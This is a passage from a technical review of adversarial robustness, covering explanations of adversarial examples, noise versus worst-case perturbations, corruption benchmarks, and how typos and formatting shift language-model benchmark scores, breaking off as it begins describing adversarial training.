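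### Bugs as well as features

Nakkiran mainly argued that some adversarial examples do not come from useful patterns. He made a dataset of all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear rule can separate black from white under perturbations of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. He trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data produced a robust network, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

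Engstrom and colleagues accept this. They say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do, and that removing bugs such as overfitting would therefore not be enough. Their experiments support only this claim, which is weaker than the original paper's title suggests.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the version with random target classes. A robust feature might be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the labels, but an attack towards "cat" may raise it slightly, say from −1 to −0.9. The change is much too small to turn a dog into a cat, yet a network can learn from it because it occurs consistently. Goh attributed at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one experiment to robust features that leaked in this way. Engstrom and colleagues reply that leakage can't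 explain the result of the next-class version, where robust features are still strongly associated with the wrong label. The 43.7% accuracy from that version is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% from the random version.

The result may not depend on the perturbations. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images that all had wrong labels, and the network still generalised to the original test set. He regards the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues answer that errors carry information about features too. If a model labels a horse in a green field "frog", a new model can learn that green backgrounds go with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs. On their view, the relabelled images could pass on useful features only because the attack had altered useful features.

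The definition of a non-robust feature has also drawn criticism. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one can produce one that counts as useful and non-robust. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous, since every dataset then has such features. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition permits these mixtures, but argue that the next-class experiment rules them out as an explanation. If the features were such mixtures, an attack would flip only the useless part, and a network trained on the result would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label and fail on the test set.

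### Compressed and overlapping features

Gao and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network rather than the data. They argue that a network often uses only a small part of the evidence that separates the classes, a tendency they call feature compression, so an attacker has to change only that part.

Their simplest theorem has d training points, each with its own label and made up of d random numbers drawn from a bell curve. When d is 10,000, any two points are about √(2d) ≈ 141 apart, so a classifier that uses the label of the nearest training point can withstand any perturbation shorter than about 70. But for a linear network that outputs 1 for a point's own class and 0 for every other class, a perturbation whose length stays constant as d grows is enough to change the answer.

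The network is fragile because its output for a given class must be 0 at all the other training points, so that output can't change along any direction those points span. With 9,999 other points in 10,000 dimensions, only one direction remains. The class's own training point typically has a component of about 1 in that direction, while its full length is about 100, so the output is unaffected by nearly everything that distinguishes this point from the others.

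This is an extreme case, because each class has only one example and so no pattern for its examples to share. Gao and colleagues do extend the argument to nonlinear networks, though, and report that it fits experiments on trained networks, including ones for ImageNet. They disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about what to do. A non-robust feature may be part of a robust one, in which case removing it from the data would discard useful evidence, and a better network would use the rest of the feature too. But if the fragility came only from the network, changing the training images shouldn't have made an ordinarily trained network so much more robust.

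Another explanation concerns how a network stores its features. A layer's activations form a vector, and researchers often think of each feature as a direction in the space of possible activations. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if these directions overlap, which is called superposition. For example, ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 activations.

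When a network reads one feature, it also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference rarely matters on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once. But suppose 200 other features each have an overlap of 0.05 with the one being read. An attacker who activates each of them by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.0 to the reading, as much as the feature itself would add if it were fully present.

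Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using small networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features active less often led the networks to pack more of them into the same space. Vulnerability rose as they did so, except for a dip at the point where features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In one comparison, the average overlap between features in a standard network was about twice that in a robust one.

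Nobody can yet control superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly in ResNet-18. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The activations of more robust networks were easier to rebuild, which they take as a sign of less superposition. This finding would also fit the account by Ilyas and colleagues, because a network that has dropped its non-robust features has fewer features to store.

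Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which they could recompute the correct label after any perturbation. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, so the representations of different classes overlap. From the network's weights, they derived the perturbation that best exploits these overlaps and compared it with the one found by projected gradient descent. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction and random perturbations score 0, the match was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. A close match is expected in a linear network, where the attack follows gradients computed from those same weights.

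Stevinson and colleagues found that as separately trained networks arranged their features more alike, the share of adversarial examples that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Correlations in the data shape the arrangement, so networks trained on similar data tend to have similar weak points. Transfer on its own therefore can't show that the data contain non-robust features. They also found the predicted patterns in attacks on image classifiers, most of which they had fitted with a deliberately narrow layer. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network fragile but isn't necessary, and they present it as complementing the explanation based on non-robust features.

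## When does random noise do harm?

Random noise does much less harm than a chosen perturbation of the same size because most of its effects cancel. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, the worst-case change of 0.01 per pixel shifted the score by 1.0, twice the gap between the top two classes. If a coin toss decides the sign of each change instead, each pixel moves the score up or down by 0.0001, and the total shift has a standard deviation of only √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The worst-case shift is 100 times this standard deviation, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs.

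The gap of 0.5 is 50 of these standard deviations, so noise of this size will practically never flip the answer. The coin-toss changes would need to be 0.5 per pixel, half the brightness range, to flip it about one time in six, while an attacker needs only 0.005 per pixel to flip it.

Only the part of a perturbation that points towards the boundary between two classes can change the prediction. In d dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one, so typically only about 1/√d of the noise's length points towards the boundary. Random noise therefore has to be on the order of √d times as large as the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the same scaling holds for nonlinear classifiers with nearly flat boundaries. For an ImageNet photo with 150,528 pixel values, √d is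 about 388.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied partly random perturbations, in which an attacker looks for the most harmful combination of m randomly chosen directions. The perturbation must be about √(d/m) times the shortest distance, so an attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions needs one only ten times as long. They tested this on four image classifiers, with m as low as d/100, and the average distances were within 10% of the prediction. In one demonstration, they combined faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" into an invisible pattern that made a network label a photo "pineapple".

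The proof requires a very flat boundary when the noise is purely random. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side. For a single random direction, the ball's radius must be at least 5d times the distance to the boundary, or about 750,000 times that distance for an ImageNet photo. Their evidence for flatness comes from two-dimensional slices through the input space, and it supports only the weaker condition for searches over about d/1,000 directions. √d is therefore a good rule of thumb for purely random noise in real networks, but it hasn't been proven for them.

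### From errors in noise to nearby errors

The same geometry also works in reverse, so a model's error rate in noise can show how close its nearest error is. Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to each pixel. The part of the noise that points towards the boundary then also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance D, the noise crosses it whenever that part exceeds D. An error rate of p therefore means that

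D = σ × z(1 − p),

where z(1 − p) is the normal quantile, the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − p.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this formula in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to argue that adversarial examples are no closer than we should expect. If σ is 0.1 and p is 1%, the quantile is 2.33 and the nearest error is about 0.23 away. A typical noise vector in three dimensions would have a length of 0.17, which is less than that distance, but with 150,528 pixel values its length is about 0.1 × 388 = 39, nearly 170 times the distance to the error. So a classifier can be right on 99% of heavily noisy copies of a photo and still have an error very close to the original. Reducing the error rate to one in a million would only about double the distance, to 0.48.

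Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. For one photo of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which gives a predicted distance of 0.246 to that class. An attack targeting the same class reached it at 0.189. However, an attack that allowed any wrong class found an error at only 0.024, so an estimate based on one wrong class can greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error.

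A classical theorem gives a related result for boundaries of any shape, but it applies to the noisy copies of an image rather than the original. If a share p of the copies are misclassified, and p is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within σ × z(1 − p) of an error. A defence can raise this limit only by lowering the error rate in noise. The original image could still be farther from any error if the boundary curves around it. Ford and colleagues found this in an adversarially trained MNIST network, which had become more robust to small perturbations without becoming more accurate in noise.

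### What a noise test can miss

Testing a classifier with many random perturbations can fail to reveal adversarial examples, even when the perturbations are large. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) show why in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a network on each. For every image they could attack, they recorded the size of the attack and then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as large.

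In the journal version (2024), they report that about 90% of test images in a typical CIFAR-10 problem were open to attack. With noise five times as long as the attack, only 2.6% of those images had even one error in the 2,000 tries. With noise ten times as long, 41% did. For two standard ImageNet networks, an attack succeeded on 94% and 97% of images, but noise ten times as long as the attack caused an error on only 2.5% and 1.4% of these.

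They prove that if a flat boundary lies at distance ε and the noise is drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2),

where n is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image and a δ of 10 × ε, this is about one in 10 million, so 2,000 tries would almost never find an error.

The real networks made errors much more often than that, probably in part because the attack followed a single gradient direction, so the nearest error may have been closer than the recorded distance. Curved boundaries could also have contributed. The experiment supports the practical warning better than it supports the exact formula.

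The result also depends on the data keeping some distance from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues studied a case with no such margin, where two classes fill the two halves of a ball. As the number of dimensions grows, most points in the ball get closer to the boundary at the same rate as the part of the noise directed towards it shrinks. Random noise therefore still causes errors in any number of dimensions. A small margin, by contrast, can make a classifier look much safer in noise tests than it is under attack.

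This doesn't contradict Ford and colleagues, because the noise in their formula is much longer. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise that causes 1% errors is about 24 times as long as the distance to a flat boundary, whereas Sutton and colleagues only tested noise up to ten times that distance. Passing a test with mild noise is therefore very weak evidence that a model can resist attacks. Testers can learn more about nearby errors by increasing the noise until the model starts to fail, then using that noise level to calculate how far away the errors are. Randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by a vote over many noisy copies, turns a similar calculation into a guarantee.

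Testing with heavy noise is also an easy way to check a claimed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that other researchers had already broken. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so researchers could have used this test to question them earlier.

### Blur, snow and other corruptions

The cancellation that weakens random noise depends on the pixels changing independently. Blur, fog and contrast shifts change many pixels together, so the √d argument doesn't apply to them. They can also be large enough to remove information the classifier needs.

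Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created a standard test of such changes called ImageNet-C. They applied 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the random arrival of light) and impulse noise (from bit errors)
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
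- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

The rules discouraged training on these corruptions because networks were supposed to be tested on corruptions they had not seen. To score a network on one corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich added up its error rates over the five severities and divided the sum by AlexNet's. ResNet-50 scored 66% on fog, for example, which means it made about two-thirds as many errors as AlexNet. The average of a network's scores over all 15 corruption types is its mean corruption error.

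ResNet-50's mean corruption error was 76.7%, but most of its advantage over AlexNet came from being more accurate on uncorrupted images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich compared how much accuracy each network lost to corruption, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. A larger network, ResNeXt-101, did better on both measures, scoring 62.2% and 80.1%. These networks date from 2019 or earlier, so their scores are a historical baseline rather than a guide to current models.

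Even small changes that aren't designed to fool a model can change its predictions. In a companion test, ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences in which an image changes slightly from one frame to the next. When the scale changed, ResNet-18's prediction differed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C contains no occlusions, translations or rotations. The file format also affects results, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted images as JPEGs. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained on noisy images and got 57% accuracy when they added the strongest Gaussian noise directly, but only 10% on the published JPEGs. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

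Robustness to noise doesn't carry over to every kind of corruption. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both improved the average score on corrupted images but worsened performance on fog and contrast corruptions. At the most severe contrast setting, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for a normally trained one.

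### Probabilistic robustness

For many uses, the chance of an error matters more than whether any perturbation within the budget can cause one. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a prediction stays correct when a random perturbation within the budget is added to the input. If 20 of 1,000 random perturbations change a correct answer, the estimate for that input is 98%. The estimate depends on how the perturbations are drawn, so a report has to include their distribution as well as the budget.

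*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods by this measure, using 229 models on seven datasets. The table gives some of its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The random perturbations change each pixel value by a uniformly random amount up to the stated limit, and the attack is AutoAttack, a strong standard attack. AT-PR is a form of adversarial training that looks for the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of errors.

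| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Probabilistic robustness, limit 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness, limit 0.12 | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 3 |
| With uniform random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 3 |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 30 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 160 |

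The ordinary network gets every image wrong under attack, but random perturbations of up to 0.03 leave 97.6% of its correct answers unchanged. Adversarial training improves both results, while training with noise improves only the result for random perturbations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that probabilistic robustness is largely a by-product of adversarial training, and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve it.

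I think the figures support a narrower conclusion, because the benchmark computes probabilistic robustness only over images that the model classified correctly before the noise was added. A model that misclassifies more clean images is therefore tested on fewer images. Zhang and colleagues leave out the misclassified images because a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense. That is reasonable, but someone using the model also cares about those images.

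Multiplying by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all test images that a model classifies correctly both with and without noise. At a limit of 0.03, this is about 93% for the ordinary network and the one trained with uniform noise, but only 84% for the adversarially trained one. At 0.12, the share is 80% for the adversarially trained network and 66% for the one trained with uniform noise. A network trained with Gaussian noise also reaches 80% at this limit, and its clean accuracy is 93.3%. For this network and uniform noise, adversarial training is worthwhile mainly if attacks are also a concern.

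## Do language models change their answers over typos and formatting?

Typos, stray spaces and rewordings do change language models' answers, even when they weren't chosen to make the model fail. The size of the effect varies widely by model, task and type of change, and some of the largest reported drops in performance come partly from edits that also changed the meaning.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. If "problem" is mistyped as "porblem", the misspelt word probably won't be in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) will split it into several pieces. The typo therefore replaces one embedding with several different ones. This is a large change in one place, unlike faint noise spread over an image, and text has no equivalent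 of shifting a pixel by one brightness step.

The number of edited letters is also a poor measure of how large a change is, since deleting "not" removes only three letters but can reverse the correct answer. Researchers instead judge an edit by whether the text keeps its meaning, which they have to check.

### Checking the meaning

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied such edits to existing tests of language models. They count an edit as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to answer it. They checked the four riskiest kinds of edit: typos, merged words, split words and deleted stopwords (short, common words such as "of"). Three experts labelled 35 examples for each combination of test and edit, and GPT-5 judged 2,400 examples, 100 for each combination.

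GPT-5 identified only five cases (0.2%) in which the edit had damaged crucial information, for example by splitting "greater than" or deleting a word that related two quantities. But its labels differed from the experts' on 6% of the cases both had labelled, so the true rate could be higher.

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite the questions and answer options of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On average across 23 models, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points, while changing only the sentence structure, such as from active to passive, lowered it by 1.6. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on grammar.

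However, in one of their examples about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option changes from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The original phrases are names of theories, and a psychology student might not recognise the reworded versions either. Kostić and colleagues do not report having people check whether the meaning was preserved. Romanou and colleagues had people rate their paraphrases, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Their word-level paraphrases lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by 0.8 points on average over six tests, while the synonyms in the MMLU study lowered the same model's score by 9.3 points. The tests differ, but lost meaning probably explains much of the gap.

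### The cost of fifteen edits

Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. Of the 15 edits they used, six alter words or spacing, three put five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text, three add material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and three paraphrase the question. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the models lost under some of these edits, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. A negative number is a gain.

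| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 78.6% | 74.0% | 66.4% | 43.5% |
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Deleted stopwords | 4.6 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Added persona | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase with other words | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.8 | −2.7 |

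The worst word-level edit lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average score across six tests by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. These averages depend heavily on the choice of tests. When Romanou and colleagues repeatedly resampled the six tests, 95% of the average drops fell between 4.2 and 10.1 points for Claude and between 4.1 and 17.2 for GPT-5.

The edits also change the text more than ordinary carelessness would. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, and about one character in ten is followed by a run of up to ten spaces. Milder edits lowered Claude's score less, by 1.9 points for split words and 0.2 points for spaces around punctuation.

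Ten of the 15 edits, from spaces around punctuation to careful paraphrases, lowered GPT-5's score by 3.5 to 5.7 points each. Spaces around punctuation lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. Because such different edits had similar effects on GPT-5, part of its drop may come from something other than the wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, so they can't separate the effect of an edit from chance variation between runs.

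They also used two tests in which models write out an answer. On HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, word-level edits reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 37% to 1%. The model copied the broken words into its code, which then wouldn't run. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, adding quotation marks, spaces and line breaks at the ends of the text reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 65% to 20%. Llama-3.3-70B lost only about 5 points to the same edits and gained 12 points from added material. A gain that large suggests that a model's score on unedited prompts can understate its ability.

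### Changes in model rankings

A single edit changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This includes cases where only two neighbouring models traded places, which leaves a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. In prompts without worked examples, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, but only 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. These last two edits, made at the ends of the text, affected the ranking more than most edits to the words did.

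Kostić and colleagues found much more stable rankings on MMLU, where their figures imply that only about 1% of all pairs of models changed order. The unedited scores of their 23 models ranged from 13% to 86%, and most gaps between them were too wide for a similar drop to reverse. On SQuAD, where models find answers in a passage, and AMEGA, a test built on 20 clinical cases written by physicians, up to about 6.5% of pairs changed order. Synonyms lowered AMEGA scores by an average of only 1.25 points out of 50. Rewording mainly affects the choice between models with similar scores.

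They also report that synonym substitutions lowered larger models' MMLU scores more, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop in score. But the smallest models' scores had little room to fall, since guessing among four options gets 25% and the one-billion-parameter Llama scored 25.7% before any edit. Llama-3.2-3B lost 21% of its score above guessing and Llama-3.3-70B lost 17%, so by this measure the larger model was slightly more robust. On the other two tests, larger models tended to lose less even without adjusting for guessing.

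### Hard questions and sensitive wordings

Romanou and colleagues split the variance in whether a model answers correctly into two parts. One part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the other comes from rewording the same question.

Suppose a model answers two questions in four wordings each. It gets one question right all four times and the other right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average score is 6/8 = 0.75 and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

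The questions' averages are 1 and 0.5. Both are 0.25 from the overall average of 0.75, so the variance between questions is 0.25² = 0.0625. Answers to the easier question don't vary, while answers to the harder one have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance due to wording is the average of 0 and 0.25, or 0.125. The total variance is 0.0625 + 0.125 = 0.1875, and wording accounts for 0.125/0.1875, or two thirds, of it.

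This share is the model's brittleness score. It was about half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. On MMLU and GPQA (a test of graduate-level science), wording accounted for over half the variance across all the models.

A model can have a low brittleness score and still perform poorly. If the model in the example had failed the harder question in all four wordings, its score would be zero, but it would also be less accurate. Harsher edits also raise the score. It can be used to compare models that face the same edits, but it doesn't measure how much of a model's variation in everyday use comes from wording.

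### Typing errors in reasoning problems

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used lighter typing errors. They altered between 5% and 30% of the words in a prompt, either replacing one letter in each with a neighbouring key or swapping two adjacent letters. For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um", which lengthen the prompt without damaging any words. They tested four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four tests, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

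When 10% of the words contained errors, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 0.845 to 0.706 with neighbouring-key typos and to 0.569 with swapped letters. With fillers, it was 0.840. Accuracy fell much less on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about a passage, where swapped letters reduced it from 0.878 to 0.812.

Part of the GSM8K loss doesn't reflect poor robustness, because the swaps also affect numerals. Turning 15 into 51 changes the correct answer to the problem, so a model that calculates correctly from the new number is marked wrong. Romanou and colleagues kept their typos out of mathematical expressions for this reason. Among problems that the models had originally solved, Zhu and colleagues found that 77% of answers became wrong when a swap affected a numeral, compared with 33% when it didn't. Changed numbers therefore make the result look worse, but swapped letters in ordinary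 words also do considerable harm.

Zhu and colleagues found that typos hurt GPT-5.4 more when it reasoned before answering, although reasoning might be expected to help by giving a model time to work out what the writer meant. Averaged over the four tests, neighbouring-key errors lowered its score by 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 with reasoning on. Swapped letters lowered it by 5.0 and 8.7 points respectively.

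They used only 100 questions per test, though, so each accuracy could easily be off by 4 points or more. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 even scored 3 points higher on one test after letters were swapped. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a much larger sample of 83,870 questions, and their results point slightly the other way. The three most harmful word-level edits lowered its score by 2.4 points when it reasoned step by step and by 2.8 when it didn't. Reasoning may help or hurt a little depending on the model, but it didn't remove the problem in either study. Both models now have successors.

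### Broken tokens and diverted attention

Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to typos breaking words into unusual tokens. Each layer of a language model updates its representation of a token by mixing in information from other tokens. The weights in this mix, called attention, add up to one, so a token that gets more attention leaves less for the rest. When letters were swapped in 30% of the words, the damaged tokens received from 17% of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B to 53% in Qwen3.5-9B. Fillers never received more than 2.5%.

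Typos also make a prompt longer, because misspelled words take up more tokens. To test whether the added length was the problem, Zhu and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on 500 GSM8K problems and included a version padded with neutral words. In the table, fragmentation is the number of new tokens relative to the length of the clean prompt.

| Prompt | Tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
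| Clean | 59 | 0.000 | 69.4% |
| Fillers | 63 | 0.010 | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 0.010 | 66.2% |
| Neighbouring keys | 62 | 0.080 | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 0.079 | 68.2% |

The neighbouring-key result fits the explanation, since those prompts had more broken tokens than the padded ones and lower accuracy. But the 2-point difference is only 10 problems out of 500. The swapped-letter result doesn't fit, because those prompts had just as many broken tokens and still had higher accuracy than the padded ones. It also conflicts with the main experiment, where the same model scored only 42.0% on GSM8K with swaps at the same rate. Zhu and colleagues don't explain this difference.

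Zhu and colleagues rely instead on a larger statistical analysis of 4,160 cases in which the model had answered the clean prompt correctly. Of the measures they compared, fragmentation best predicted whether the answer became wrong. But fragmentation alone isn't enough to cause an error. Simulated scanning errors broke even more tokens than swapped letters did, yet they hardly affected Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on GSM8K. The researchers suggest this is because the pieces were more familiar to the model.

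Zhu and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly with a restoration experiment. They ran each model on the clean and misspelt versions of 100 GSM8K problems and matched up the tokens. They then repeated the misspelt run, replacing its attention scores, its embeddings, or both with those from the clean run.

Swapped letters lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 34 points. Restoring only the attention lowered it by about another 14 points, or 41% of the original loss. Restoring only the embeddings recovered 56% of the loss, and restoring both the attention and the embeddings recovered 71%. Restoring both recovered 54% of the loss for Mistral-7B and 45% for Gemma-2-9B. The estimate for Qwen3.5-9B was negative but too uncertain to interpret, because that model had lost only 14 points.

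Attention and content evidently depend on each other, since attending to the right place doesn't help if it contains a meaningless fragment. Diverted attention is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the errors, and Zhu and colleagues made accuracy worse when they suppressed attention to unusual tokens. The recovery from restoring both attention and content is less informative, because this puts back most of the clean prompt, including any numbers that the swaps had changed.

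### A single character between examples

Formatting can change a model's answers even when the words stay the same. Prompts often include a few solved examples before the question, with a separator between them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the separator, trying 30 options that included the line break and common punctuation marks.

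Su and colleagues could make any of three models rank first on MMLU by changing the separator used in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.0% with line breaks and 33.7% with "&", while Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 41.5% to 65.0% and Gemma-2-9B from 30.8% to 60.2%. A larger model wasn't reliably less sensitive to the separator. Llama-3.1-70B's score varied by 16 points on MMLU and by 40 on a test of common sense, where the 8B version's score varied by 29.

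GPT-4o had the widest range of MMLU scores, from 33.0% with "?" as the separator to 78.6% with "@". Its average over all separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounted for more than half of the variance. The gap between the best and worst scores is therefore a poor measure of how much a typical choice of separator matters.

The set-up may also have made the models look more fragile. Su and colleagues put the examples and the question into a single user message and didn't try to get the best score from any model. Kostić and colleagues measured 62.8% for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU with no examples, well above its best result with any separator. The examples themselves probably confused the model about what to do, in addition to any effect of the separator.

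### The distance between two wordings

Text is discrete, but a model's internal representations are lists of ordinary numbers, so the gradient argument for images also applies to them. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, consider the representations h₀ and h₁ of two prompts with the same meaning. If they are close together, the change in the logarithm of the correct answer's probability is at most about

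(length of the gradient at h₀) × (distance from h₀ to h₁).

For example, with a gradient of length 0.05 and a distance of 70, the logarithm of the probability could change by 3.5, which changes the probability by a factor of about 33.

Liu and Chu measured both quantities for 12 prompt templates on models of up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between two versions of a prompt grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not by enough to keep the product of the two small. In an image classifier, by contrast, pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the network. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they spread equivalent prompts apart. They also found that the template usually affected the scores for the next token more than the question did.

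The comparison with the image classifier isn't quite fair. Liu and Chu scaled the image representations to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 shows that the language model's representations were much longer, and the distance may have grown partly because they got longer. The formula is also an approximation for small distances and doesn't give a guarantee as m/L does. As a check, Liu and Chu forced the two representations to be equal at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. That would probably happen in any network, so it doesn't show why ordinary training leaves the representations apart.

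### Repairing the prompt or training the model

Correcting the text before the model reads it does not reliably help, and can lower accuracy. In tests by Zhu and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key errors on BoolQ and 13% on GSM8K, but it made the results for swapped letters worse because it sometimes chose the wrong word. When the model rewrote its own prompts, accuracy on BoolQ with neighbouring-key errors fell from 73% to 13%, because it also rewrote the passages that the questions were about. Each of these tests used only 100 questions. Changed numbers are even harder to correct, because an error that turns 15 into 51 still produces a valid number.

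Formatting is easier to deal with, because the person writing the prompt can explain it. Su and colleagues added a line that named the separator, and Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU rose from 49.7% to 63.9%, so some of the sensitivity came from an ambiguous prompt. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on text with randomly varied separators, but this didn't make it less sensitive. They suspect this is because the training data contained no prompts with solved examples.

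Zhu and colleagues argue that protection against typos must come from training or from a different way of representing text, because the prompt often lacks the information needed to undo an error. One existing method, BPE-dropout, randomly varies how the tokenizer splits words during training so that the model doesn't depend on one standard split. They recommend work on such methods but didn't test them on their own models.

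## What makes predictions more stable, and at what cost?

Developers can make a classifier's predictions more stable by training it on worst-case perturbations, by having it vote over many noisy copies of each input, or by limiting how steeply its outputs can change. Training on worst-case perturbations works best against known attacks, but only the other two methods can provide a proof of stability. All three have drawbacks, usually lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs or more computation.

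### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make its average loss on the training inputs small. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst perturbation of each input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

minimise, over the weights, the average of (the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause).

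The inner part, finding the largest loss, is an attack on the current network. The outer part is training. For each batch of images, the two alternate as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around each image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every pixel value a fixed step in the direction of its gradient's sign.
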